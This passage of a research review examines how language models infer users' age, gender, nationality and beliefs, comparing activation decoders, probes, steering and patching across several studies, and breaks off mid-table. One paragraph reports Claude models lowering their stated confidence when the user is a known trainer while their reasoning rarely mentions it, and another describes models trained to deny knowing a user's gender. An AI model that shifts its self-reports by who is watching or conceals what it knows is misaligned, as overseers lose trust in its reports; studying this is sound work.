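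The result shows only that the fact is readable by the end of the question. The decoder receives all the question's tokens at once, so the fact might be readable from "calories" onwards or only at the question mark. The researchers also designed the questions so that a good answer depends on the attribute. How much the user exercises is relevant to a question about calories but not to one about the capital of Peru. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could still read stated gender, race and class after several turns on other topics, but exercise habits may not persist like this.

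### Revealed belief

The SynthSys dataset covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Choi and colleagues kept a pair of system prompt and question only if the model's reply reflected the fact in the prompt. This left 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (about a fifth) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 109,514 of 421,632 (about a quarter) for the 70B version. The decoder's accuracy on this dataset therefore applies to cases where the reply reflected the fact. Running the decoder on the rejected pairs might show whether the model also carries facts forward when it doesn't use them.

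The filter relies on what the researchers call revealed belief, the attribute value that the model's own answers presuppose. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user is Japanese. To measure this, the model writes two replies to each question. GPT-4.1-mini, which sees the question and the reply but not the system prompt, then picks the value that the assistant assumed from a list that includes "none of the above". The revealed belief is a set of probabilities,

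p(a) = average over replies and orderings of P(judge picks a | question, reply),

where the orderings are random arrangements of the list. A pair passes if the stated value has the highest probability and

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01,

where p₀ comes from the same question with an empty system prompt. The second condition deals with defaults. Llama tends to assume that users are American, so its reply to an American would look right even if it had ignored the system prompt. However, a margin of 0.01 is very small for two replies. When the system prompt has no effect, random variation alone could exceed it almost half the time, so some pairs with default values probably passed by luck.

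Filtering can also make a question's wording predict its label. If the model adjusts its answer to some question only for people who exercise daily, that question will mostly pass the filter with the label "daily". A text classifier fitted on the questions alone would measure this leak. It is probably small, but it means the baseline isn't exactly chance.

A model's revealed belief about a user can be false. In the study's opening example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the model infers that the user is French and gives an exchange rate against the euro. If the user is actually a Canadian tourist, the revealed belief is still "French", because that inference shaped the reply. A probe trained on users' true attributes therefore gets a misleading label whenever the model is wrong about a user.

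The measurement depends on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. The probes in *What gives you away* default strongly to male on a smaller Llama model. Two requests can suggest opposite beliefs about the same person, and it is hard to say which, if either, the model held before the request.

This was a particular problem for PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants answered a survey about themselves. Two requests worked reasonably well for gender in the 8B model, one for a hypothetical Wikipedia infobox about the user and one for a hypothetical obituary. The researchers kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the 70B model or for other attributes, and used the survey answers in those cases.

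Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, define belief more directly, as the probabilities the model assigns to answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, averaged over several wordings and orderings. This definition is easier to apply to many attributes, but it would misrepresent the beliefs of a model that avoids stating what it has inferred. Choi and colleagues treat direct questions as a baseline for the decoder to outperform.

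### A decoder that takes questions

The decoder follows LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced. They fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations and used it, among other things, to uncover hidden system prompts. Their training activations came from the system prompt alone, the user's message alone, or the user's message with the reply, according to *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025).

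Choi and colleagues' decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt begins with a row of question marks, one for each token of the user's message, and the researchers replace the activations at those positions with the saved ones. An ordinary question follows, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training adjusts a small set of added weights to maximize

log p(answer | question, saved activations).

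One version of the decoder takes activations from the middle layer (layer 15 in the 8B model) and receives them at its own layer 0. Another takes activations from every layer and receives each layer's activations at its own corresponding layer. For the main tests, the researchers trained the decoder on 74 attributes and held out gender, age group, religious affiliation, region, employment and marital status. The decoder could still answer questions about the held-out attributes, often at least as well as Llama did when asked directly.

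The linear probes used for comparison instead read the last five template tokens at the middle layer, because a probe needs an input of fixed size and users' messages vary in length. Decoders trained on all 80 attributes beat probes trained on the same synthetic data. On PRISM, for attributes other than gender, they also beat probes trained on PRISM itself. Choi and colleagues see this as a reason not to train a separate probe for every attribute, since probes transfer poorly to new formats.

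The reading position could account for some of the decoder's advantage. When a user asks how to pay off credit card debt, the model may have little need for the user's marital status as it begins to answer, so the template tokens may barely represent it. The user's own words would then be a better place to read it. The probes also have many weights to fit, 20,480 per class, because each takes five Llama-3.1-8B activations of 4,096 numbers joined end to end. A probe could instead take the average of the activations over the user's message, which also has a fixed size. This would help separate the effect of the position from that of the decoder.

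### Three datasets and the wording objection

| Dataset | Where the evidence about the user is | What the decoder reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SynthSys | System prompt | The user's question |
| SelfDescribe | The user's message | The same message |
| PRISM | Anywhere in a real conversation | The last user message |

Only SynthSys keeps the evidence out of the tokens the decoder reads. In SelfDescribe, users describe themselves with stereotypes, such as "I can't start my day without a steaming bowl of kimchi jjigae", then ask for a Wikipedia infobox. A decoder that receives the activations at "kimchi" could recognize the dish and answer "South Korea" from its own knowledge, regardless of what the model under study had inferred.

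*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a real danger. Li and colleagues trained decoders on Pan and colleagues' data and asked the decoders factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question, and so did the same model given only the text, without activations. On Ministral-8B, the model given only the text did better, averaging 0.68 against the decoder's 0.61. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and on most of the tasks, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the decoder's.

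In another experiment, they trained a decoder on invented facts about fictional people, then gave it activations from a model that had never been given those facts. A faithful decoder should have found none of them, but this decoder gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lowest of these scores, but it is unlikely to explain the highest.

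Li and colleagues did not test Transluce's decoders, but one of Choi and colleagues' results is consistent with the criticism. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' general data, with no special training on users, scored almost perfectly on SelfDescribe. General knowledge, such as where kimchi comes from, is enough to do well on that test. The criticism applies much less to SynthSys, because a decoder can't work out from general knowledge how often a particular user exercises.

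### Asking the model instead

There would be less need to read a model's activations if its answers revealed what it had inferred about users. On PRISM, the 8B decoder matched users' stated gender in 61% of conversations, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. The difference is modest, and the study doesn't report the gender split of the conversations. If 60% of them came from men, always answering "male" would be nearly as accurate as the decoder.

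The decoder matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of conversations, compared with 61% for users' true gender, and it predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on true gender. If both of the decoder's scores come from the same conversations, the revealed belief must be wrong in at least 12% of them, because otherwise the decoder couldn't match it 12 points more often than it matches the truth. The activations come from before the request for an infobox or obituary, so they can't reflect it. This makes the 73% better evidence about timing than a reading at the end of a suffix about the user's gender. But the 73%, like the 61%, may reflect a default answer. If Llama wrote male infoboxes for most users, a decoder that usually answered "male" would often agree with it.

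For the 70B model, the decoder identified users' stated gender with an accuracy of 0.47. Asking the model an open question ("What gender do you think I am?") gave 0.26, and asking a multiple-choice question gave 0.06. Random guessing among three or four options would score at least 0.25, so Llama must have systematically chosen an answer that fits few users, perhaps because its training discourages guesses about gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

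The decoder's score of 0.47 is also low. If about half the users were men, always answering "male" would match or beat it. The comparison shows that the decoder gives a relevant answer more often than the model does, but it remains doubtful whether the activations at the last message reveal much about these users' gender.

Karvonen and colleagues studied versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to answer questions as if the user were always of one gender, and to deny having this information when asked. A decoder trained on a broader mix of tasks recovered the gender from the activations more often than earlier interpretability methods did. The prompts didn't mention the user's gender, so a text classifier could not have found it there. However, the models had learned it in training, so they weren't inferring it from a message. Karvonen and colleagues gave the decoder activations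 from the whole prompt, and found that a shorter selection of tokens could work better for gender.

A fact about the user can also affect replies where it has no obvious relevance. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models a user's name, email address and job before unrelated tasks. In one task, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its stated confidence fell by 5 percentage points when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Confidence also fell for 22 of 24 models from six families when the researchers compared Askell with ordinary users. In the main experiments, the models' reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. The researchers did not read any activations, so it is unclear whether the models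 represented the user's identity at the tokens of each task.

### Good readers and poor steering

Choi and colleagues tested whether a decoder had found information that the model uses. They altered the activations until the decoder's answer changed. To do this, they wrote ten questions with answers that assumed a different value, for example that a Swiss user was Lebanese, and took 20 small gradient steps on the activations to make the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the altered activations back into Llama and checked whether its output also changed.

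The two versions of the decoder read the value about equally well, but steering with them had very different effects. Steering with the version that reads every layer usually moved Llama's output to the new value. When the decoder read only layer 15, steering changed the decoder's answer, but Llama's output mostly kept to the original value.

Part of the reason may be that by layer 15, later tokens have already attended to the user's words many times and may have copied "Switzerland" from them. Changing the user's tokens at layer 15 leaves those copies in place, while changing them at every layer removes "Switzerland" before later tokens can copy it. The gradient steps may also exploit quirks of the decoder, finding changes that affect its answer but have little effect on Llama. Consistent with this, even the decoder that reads every layer switched almost at once, while Llama changed more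 gradually.

Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that steering at one layer can be enough if the method is trained for it. They compress the last token's activation into 128 numbers, trained so that writing them into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation makes the copy give the same answers about the user. Steering with these numbers at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering at that layer. The test favours their method because the training optimized for multiple-choice answers of this kind, but the 57-point gap is still large.

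Choi and colleagues also edited individual neurons. To find relevant neurons, they used their organization's circuit-tracing method, apparently the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It scores a neuron with activation v by v · ∂m/∂v, where m measures the output of interest and the derivative comes from a simplified, partly linear version of the model. They picked 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea from those with the highest scores. They then raised these neurons' activations at the tokens of the user's self-description and had Llama fill in the country in the infobox.

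Stronger edits made Llama more likely to write the new country. The researchers changed nothing at later positions, so the effect must have travelled from the user's words to the point where Llama names a country. Both versions of the decoder tracked the change reasonably well, although they were not trained on such edits. The edits can be extreme, at up to 0.9 times a value that a neuron exceeds at about one token in ten million. They show that activations at the user's words can determine the inferred country, but not that they normally do.

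Both steering experiments used SelfDescribe, where the evidence is in the user's message, so they don't test whether the copied fact in SynthSys affects the reply. When Llama answers the question about calories, it can attend directly to the system prompt, so the copy at the user's words may make no difference. Patching the question's activations from a daily exerciser's run into a monthly exerciser's run could easily test this, because the question's tokens line up in the two runs. If Llama then recommended more calories, that would show that the copy affects the reply.

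### Gender in a question about brain fog

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, again used SynthSys but limited how much of the activations the decoder receives. They put a simple encoder between the activations and the decoder. For an activation a, it computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b),

where W₁a + b gives a score to each of 32,768 concepts and TopK sets all but the 16 highest to zero. The encoder never sees the question that the decoder has to answer. It learned its concepts from web text, by encoding the activations at 16 tokens so that the decoder could predict the next 16.

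Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes and tested it on gender and age. After training on at least 36 million tokens of web text, it was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Sixteen concepts per token therefore contain most of the information the LatentQA decoder uses for this task. Replacing the encoder with a standard sparse autoencoder made the results much worse, so the choice of concepts matters.

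An automated process also writes a description of each concept from the texts that activate it. In one example, the system prompt states that the user is a woman, and the user asks what might help with brain fog and difficulty concentrating. The concepts active at the user's words include one for tokens such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another example, the system prompt mentions "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts include one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis", although neither name appears in the prompt.

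As with the sparse autoencoder's feature for Russian, the encoder is unlikely to have made the inference itself, so these examples make it more likely that Llama represents gender at the user's words. But there are only two examples, and a 13-token question can have up to 208 active concepts, some of which might relate to gender by chance. Each question also appears with only one system prompt. Text about brain fog often concerns pregnancy or menopause, so the concept for "her" and "she" might have been active even if the system prompt had described a man.

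## When the first impression is contradicted or the user changes

Claude Opus 4.6's guess about the Russian speaker lasted from the sixth word to the reply, but nothing in the message contradicted it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández tested conversations with contradictory cues. Simulated users stated who they were, then spent six rounds discussing things that people associate with a different group. In many of these conversations, the model's guess about the user came to match the later hints instead of the statement.

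### One statement against six hints

The experiment used three open chat models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). It covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Users opened either with a greeting that disclosed nothing or with one that named their group, such as "Hi, I'm a woman." In each later round, they mentioned a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asked for advice about it. The researchers took most of their 404 stereotyped items from social science articles. They generated 250 conversations for every combination of introduction and stereotype, 14,000 in total.

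They measured each model at the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds. Each time, they temporarily inserted Chen and colleagues' elicitation suffix and recorded a linear probe's prediction and the surprisal of each group's name at the end of the suffix. Surprisal is −ln P(w), where P(w) is the probability that the model gives to a group's name w as the next word. They counted how often each group's name had the lowest surprisal, and therefore the highest probability.

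The probes were trained only on introductions, including some that disclosed nothing, and reached 100% accuracy. The introductions use a short list of descriptions ("a woman", "an aunt", "a wife"), so a classifier that only counts words would probably do as well. After six rounds of conversation on neutral topics, the probes still identified the stated group at least 91% of the time in Llama and 87% in Gemma, much as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did after several turns on other subjects. In OLMo, accuracy fell to 67% for age and 44% for gender.

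OLMo's probe had stopped working at the later position, but the model still had the information. The probe recognized only 9% of the users who had introduced themselves as women, while a female label still had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of the same conversations. Gemma's age probe failed differently. After six neutral rounds, it classed every user who had disclosed nothing as a child, although it had a "no information" class for such users.

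Lampinen and colleagues give another reason to distrust probes trained only on the openings of conversations. Their direction for factual answers flipped during long conversations. A simpler version, fitted only on questions with no conversation before them, flipped within a few exchanges after they told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day".

With that caution, here is how often each measure favoured the stated group and the stereotyped group after six conflicting rounds:

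| Model | User's statement | Later stereotypes | Probe: stated / stereotyped | Lowest surprisal: stated / stereotyped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Male | Female | 56% / 41% | 51% / 50% |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic | 24% / 74% | 40% / 59% |
| Llama | Male | Female | 61% / 29% | 31% / 69% |
| Llama | Asian | Hispanic | 99% / 1% | 16% / 84% |
| Llama | White | Asian | 43% / 54% | 100% / 0% |
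| OLMo | Male | Female | 42% / 0% | 86% / 14% |

The probe percentages need not add up to 100, because the probe can also choose a third group or "no information".

The result for gender is the most convincing. On both measures, all three models became less likely to infer a user's stated gender when a man had stereotypically female interests or a woman had stereotypically male ones. Gemma's inferences about race changed in the same way for most combinations, although stereotypes about white people had little effect.

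For race in Llama, whether the first impression survived depends on which of the two measures is used. When Asian users discussed stereotypically Hispanic interests, the probe almost always chose "Asian", while surprisal usually favoured "Hispanic". Both measurements come from the end of the same suffix, so reading position can't explain the difference. The probe may respond mainly to the word "Asian" in the introduction, which resembles its training data, while surprisal also depends on how common each label is and which related words appeared recently.

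Some shift is reasonable because hobbies are evidence, but they should rarely outweigh an outright statement. Suppose six independent interests are each twice as common among women as among men. Together they favour "woman" by 2⁶ = 64 to 1. They would outweigh "I'm a man" only if women said it at more than 1/64 of the rate men do. Gemma's shift is much larger than this reasoning supports.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model keeps its first impression of the user. If anything, recent topics had too much influence. But every reading came after the suffix, so the results don't show whether the stated gender was still readable at the tokens of the user's own words.

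### Effects on the answers and a repair

The stereotypes affected the models' answers less than their internal readings. When asked directly (e.g. "What is my race?"), the models almost never named the stereotyped group, but Gemma became less likely to repeat what the user had said. It correctly named the race of Black users in 72% of answers after neutral topics, but in only 18% after stereotypically Hispanic ones.

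The researchers also asked indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user enjoying a favourite hobby. In the conversations with conflicting gender cues, Gemma mentioned only the stereotyped gender in 8% to 26% of answers, 8 to 20 percentage points more than after neutral topics. For men with stereotypically female interests, it did so in 9% of answers, while the probe classified 41% of these men as women.

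The study counted keywords that name a group and did not measure whether the answers got worse. The count also missed subtler adaptation. For example, Llama sometimes replied in Spanish to users who had said they were Hispanic, and it offered "budget-friendly" options to users with low incomes. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that assumptions about users can lower the quality of advice, such as less suitable college and neighbourhood recommendations for Black users. Nobody has shown that a user whose interests contradict a stated identity gets worse advice than one whose interests are neutral.

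To restore the stated identity, the researchers steered the models along the probe's weights for that group in ten of the later layers. They did this only while testing the model, not during the conversation. The paper's text reports that the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, but its tables include some lower results. For example, the rate rose from 14% to 69% for Hispanic users with stereotypically Black interests in Gemma, and from 31% to 53% for non-binary users with stereotypically male interests in Llama.

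Surprisal is an easy test for this method because it measures whether steering makes a group's name more likely at the same place where the probe learned its direction. Steering also improved many results on the indirect questions, which are a harder test. For women with stereotypically male interests, the share of OLMo's answers that mentioned only the stated gender rose from 26% to 92%. But in Llama, mentions of the stated group fell for Hispanic users and teenagers.

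When the researchers steered Gemma towards "male" at two and a half times their chosen strength, its story placed the user in his "working son". The probe's training introductions described some men as "a son", so the steering direction probably encodes some of the wording of those introductions as well as the user's gender.

The repair also requires knowing what the user said. For users who had disclosed nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, which often backfired. After stereotypically Hispanic conversations, Llama's indirect answers mentioned only Hispanic people 34% of the time without steering and 42% with it.

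### A new user at the keyboard

A model's impression of the user may become wrong because someone else starts typing. *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, a forum post, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and age. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations in which one user sent two messages and a user from a different age group sent the next three. Someone announced the change in 48 conversations, and nobody did in another 48. Each set included four conversations for every ordered pair of different age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult).

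The author trained the age probe on Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations and read layer 20 at the end of their suffix. The author then added turns one at a time, each a user message and the assistant's reply, until the probe predicted the new user's age group. The probe did so almost at once when the change of user was announced. Without an announcement, it took an average of zero to two turns, depending on the new user's age group.

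The quick response to announcements is unsurprising, because they can reveal who the new user is. In one example, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs goes to bed and the next user writes, "Hi, this is his mother." The unannounced changes are more interesting, but they often change the topic and style as well as the user. One conversation moves from a teddy bear with a button eye to a memo about project deadlines. The author had already found that nouns associated with an age group drive the probe's predictions, and a commenter warned that the topic and the suffix might both leak into them. A probe that only followed the latest topic would produce much the same result.

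By the end of a turn, the probe could also pick up the new user's age from the assistant's replies, because Gemini wrote them and addressed children in a noticeably different tone. The author therefore also checked the probe after every message in two announced and two unannounced child-to-adult conversations. In both announced conversations, the probe favoured "adult" from the new user's first message. In one unannounced conversation, it settled on "adult" at the new user's second message, but in the other it still favoured "adolescent" at that point.

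That lag looks like inertia, but to show that, the experiment would also need to test the last three messages without the first two. If the probe still took two messages to classify the user as an adult, the delay would reflect weak evidence in those messages rather than a lingering impression of the child.

The mistaken "adolescent" may come from a blend of evidence for a child and for an adult. In the post's plot of the activations, the four age groups lie along a smooth curve from young to old, so such a blend could land near "adolescent". This might also explain why the probe recognized every change to an adolescent immediately. With only 12 such conversations in each set, though, the immediate recognition could equally reflect a general tendency of the probe to predict "adolescent" when the evidence is mixed.

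### Stored impression or fresh estimate

A model could combine old and new evidence in two ways. It might form an impression at the first message, keep it, and adjust it as further cues arrive:

eₜ = f(eₜ₋₁, cₜ),

where eₜ is the estimate after message t and cₜ is the evidence in that message. Alternatively, it might compute a fresh estimate each time from all the evidence it can still see:

eₜ = g(c₁, c₂, …, cₜ).

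The estimates alone can't show whether the model updates a stored impression or makes a fresh calculation from all the cues. Substituting the first formula into itself gives a function of all the cues, so a fresh calculation could produce any sequence of estimates that a stored impression does. Neither Gemma's shift towards the stereotyped group nor the delay in the age experiment shows which process the model uses.

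Under the causal mask, either kind of updating has to happen at new positions. The difference lies in where those positions get their information. A stored impression has to be available at tokens after the original cue, whereas a fresh estimate needs access to the cue itself. This leads to different predictions:

| Intervention during a later message | If the model relies on a stored impression | If it makes a fresh estimate |
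| --- | --- | --- |
| Block attention to the original cue words only | The estimate survives | The cue's influence disappears |
| Block attention to everything between the cue and the latest message | The cue's influence disappears | The estimate survives |
| Replace activations after the cue with those from a different user | The estimate changes | The estimate barely changes |

The difference is smaller in practice because attention reads activations rather than raw words. In the earlier mortgage example, the activation at "wife" keeps the model's first interpretation of the word, so even a fresh estimate may retain some of an early mistake.

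### Blocking access to the first message

One experiment blocks part of the early text. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) studies whether Qwen3-8B keeps track of what a user believes about a factual claim, such as whether honey goes bad. A belief is a different kind of attribute from age or gender, but the question about timing is the same. GPT-5-mini simulated users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure about each of 121 claims, producing 1,452 conversations. After revealing the belief, the user discussed unrelated topics for three to six turns, then returned to the claim with a neutral question.

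Kamdar trained separate probes for the user's belief and for whether the claim was true, and tested both on claims left out of their training data.

| Last token read | User's belief: probe | User's belief: word counts | Truth of the claim: probe | Truth of the claim: word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First message about the claim | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Final message, after the detour | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |

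The probe's lead over word counts in identifying the user's belief grows from 7 points to 24, and Kamdar takes this as a sign that the later signal goes beyond wording. But the first message is still part of the conversation, and a text classifier that looked only at that message should score about 86%, better than the probe's 82%. The later result shows that the information reaches a token several turns away, but not that the model has inferred more than the words reveal.

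Next, Kamdar blocked the final token from attending to the part of the first message that revealed the belief, in every layer and attention head, and retrained the probes. Their accuracy in predicting the user's belief fell to 38–40%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Their accuracy in predicting whether the claim was true stayed above 80%, so the block had not simply removed all information from the final token.

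The post interprets this as retrieval through attention rather than a belief carried forward in the residual stream. But either way, the final token must have received the belief through attention, so the useful question is which tokens it attended to. If the model had copied the belief from turn to turn, the final token could have gotten it from an intermediate message. The collapse suggests those copies were absent or too weak for the probe to detect.

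The size of the drop in accuracy is a little surprising, because the final token could still attend to the assistant's first reply, and a reply that corrects the user would normally reveal the user's mistake. The final token could also attend to earlier words in the final question, which could attend freely to the first message. A replication that blocked other parts of the conversation would help explain why the final token got so little information through these routes.

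The experiment rules out a chain of strong copies in this setting, but the model may still have stored an impression at the first message. By the end of that message, the probe could already decode the belief with 93% accuracy. Blocking the message removed both the user's words and any conclusion stored with them, so at the final token the model might have been retrieving that conclusion or inferring it again from the words.

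Kamdar also tried to change the replies by steering and patching, but neither worked reliably. The directions for "the user believes this" had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between claims. At 0.15, the average direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.39 with each individual direction. That may be enough for a probe to work on new claims but too little for steering. Without a reliable change in the replies, these experiments provide no evidence that Qwen used the belief it retrieved.

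### Evidence from stories, personas and dialogue partners

A model could also store a partly processed record and finish the calculation when needed. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this pattern in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their short stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. At the token for each drink, the model stores a record of which character and container the drink belongs to. When the question arrives, it uses this record to find the right drink.

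The researchers tested this by copying activations between two versions of a story. At the last token before the answer, patches in layers 34 to 52 could make the model answer "beer" when the correct answer was "coffee" in one version and "tea" in the other. These patches copied a reference to a place in the story, and the model retrieved whichever drink was there. Patching transferred the drink itself only after layer 56. Storing references makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because the question isn't available while it processes the story. The model may treat clues about users similarly, but a fictional character's drink is stated explicitly, while an inference about a user's age may depend on many weak hints.

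Work on personas is closer in subject, though the prompt assigns the model an identity, so the model doesn't have to infer one. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) patched the output of the first feedforward layer at the identity word alone. The effect was nearly as large as patching that layer at every position, and it faded quickly in later layers. Several attention heads around layers 9 to 13 attended strongly to words for racial identities. These results are consistent with the model adding information to the identity word's representation in early layers and using it at later tokens through attention.

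*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows why such tests need an output that depends on the attribute. Robbani patched identity words while Mistral-7B predicted how different demographic groups would answer survey questions. Even replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error, so a patch at one early token is unlikely to move them more.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) examines an attribute that the model does have to infer. In 28 dialogues, two simulated researchers at levels from high-school student to professor planned a study without stating their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti probed Llama-3.3-70B for the partner's level just before each of the 12 turns. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance by layer 40, while simple features of the text gave 0.32. With only 56 examples per turn, the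 study can't reliably show at which turn the level becomes readable.

Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference between activations for two levels of expertise and added it at a single layer. Adding it at layer 8 produced only 1% of the full change in a reading at the last layer, compared with 86% at layer 36. They conclude that the model represents expertise well before using it. But as with the emoji patches, later layers may have restored the estimate from earlier messages that the patch left unchanged. Distinguishing between these explanations would require patching the earlier messages too. The percentages are also less reliable because the late reading comes from a region where expertise is barely decodable.

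No published experiment appears to have blocked or patched early positions to test how long a model's demographic guess about a user lasts. A researcher could do this with the conversations that contain conflicting gender cues, by blocking later tokens from attending to "man" in "Hi, I'm a man" while leaving the rest of the introduction and the model's first reply visible. If the model still favoured "male" on neutral topics, it would be relying on information stored at tokens after that word. Repeating the test with conflicting topics would show whether the stored impression changes or the model stops using it.

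## Real conversations: how much text an inference needs

Real users seldom state their age or gender. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT, and used a language model to classify the personal information in them. By their percentages, about one message in 200 mainly disclosed the user's age, and one in 1,100 the user's gender. If gender disclosures were random and evenly spread across users, a user would have to send about 740 messages to have a 50% chance of making one. The real number is probably lower, because each message got only one category, and "As a mother" could have been classified as family life. Still, a language model usually has to infer these traits from hints, which are much weaker in real conversations than in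 role-played ones.

### Probes on surveyed users

*Reading Between the Prompts*, by Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández, used simulated users. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), the three worked with Gabriele Sarti on two collections of English conversations with real users who had been surveyed. PRISM, which Transluce also used, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Three quarters of those conversations open with a prewritten prompt, such as a request for popular cafés in Pondicherry.

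The researchers trained linear probes at the last token of each conversation, in every layer of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They scored them by macro F1. For a single class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right, and R is the share of the class that the probe finds. The macro average counts every class equally, so a probe that always names the largest class scores badly.

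With all classes included, the best probes scored only about 0.4. In some of the later layers, they beat both random guessing and always guessing the largest class, except for education on PRISM. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read. When the researchers kept only two classes of equal size, the best scores rose to about 0.7, where chance is 0.5. But many of these pairs were extremes. For age in PRISM, the task was to distinguish users aged 18 to 24 from users over 55, based on a whole conversation. On role-played conversations, Chen and colleagues' control probes sorted users into four age groups with 0.96 accuracy.

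A low score could mean that the activations lack information that is in the text, or that the text contains little information about the user. To help distinguish these two explanations, the researchers gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much stronger open model, and asked it to pick the user's group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group | Random guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
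| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

These are micro-averaged F1 scores, which equal the percentage correct if every conversation gets exactly one label. Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that a user was over 55. Its gender score is close to the 61% that Transluce's decoder reached on PRISM, so the text itself is probably a large part of why these inferences are hard.

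However, Kimi had no labelled examples, while the probes had thousands. A text classifier trained on the same labels could score higher than Kimi, but the study does not include one. The probes also used only the last token. If the conversations ended with the assistant's reply, as the published examples do, a probe on the user's own words might detect more.

### Topic and advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether these conversations change the advice that follows. They appended questions about salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics, 50 of each, and compared the answers across groups. Where two groups' recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, even the most distinct groups got different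 answers to at most two questions in 50.

The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. In Gemma's case, the salaries recommended to two PRISM users differed on average by these amounts:

| | Same group | Different group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains when topic and group both match, so PRISM's 22 broad topics leave much of it unexplained. In the Community Alignment Dataset, which has much finer topics, a regression explained 78% of the variance in Llama's recommended salaries, with topics as the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and those about budget travel or job searches lowered it.

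A conversation's topic partly indicates who the user is. Younger people ask about job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower recommendations on average. But a model can produce that gap without representing anyone's age, so unequal advice to real groups is weak evidence that the model represents who its users are.

The results don't rule one out either, because the researchers compared the advice with users' true attributes rather than with the model's guesses. Suppose a model mistakes half of all women for men and recommends higher salaries to anyone it classifies as a man. The gap in recommended salaries between actual men and women would then understate the guess's effect on the advice. Predicting the advice from a probe's output, with topic held fixed, would be a better test.

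### From 5% of a history to all of it

A single conversation may be too short to infer who the user is. Zaman and Garimella used people's complete ChatGPT histories to measure how guesses improve with more text. Their final sample was 1,057 users recruited through a crowd-work platform: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They discarded ChatGPT's replies and any message that a filter flagged for stating the user's demographics. Then they gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the first 5% of each user's remaining messages, the first 10%, and so on up to 100%. Each time, Llama wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and guessed the user's country, gender or age bracket.

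| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
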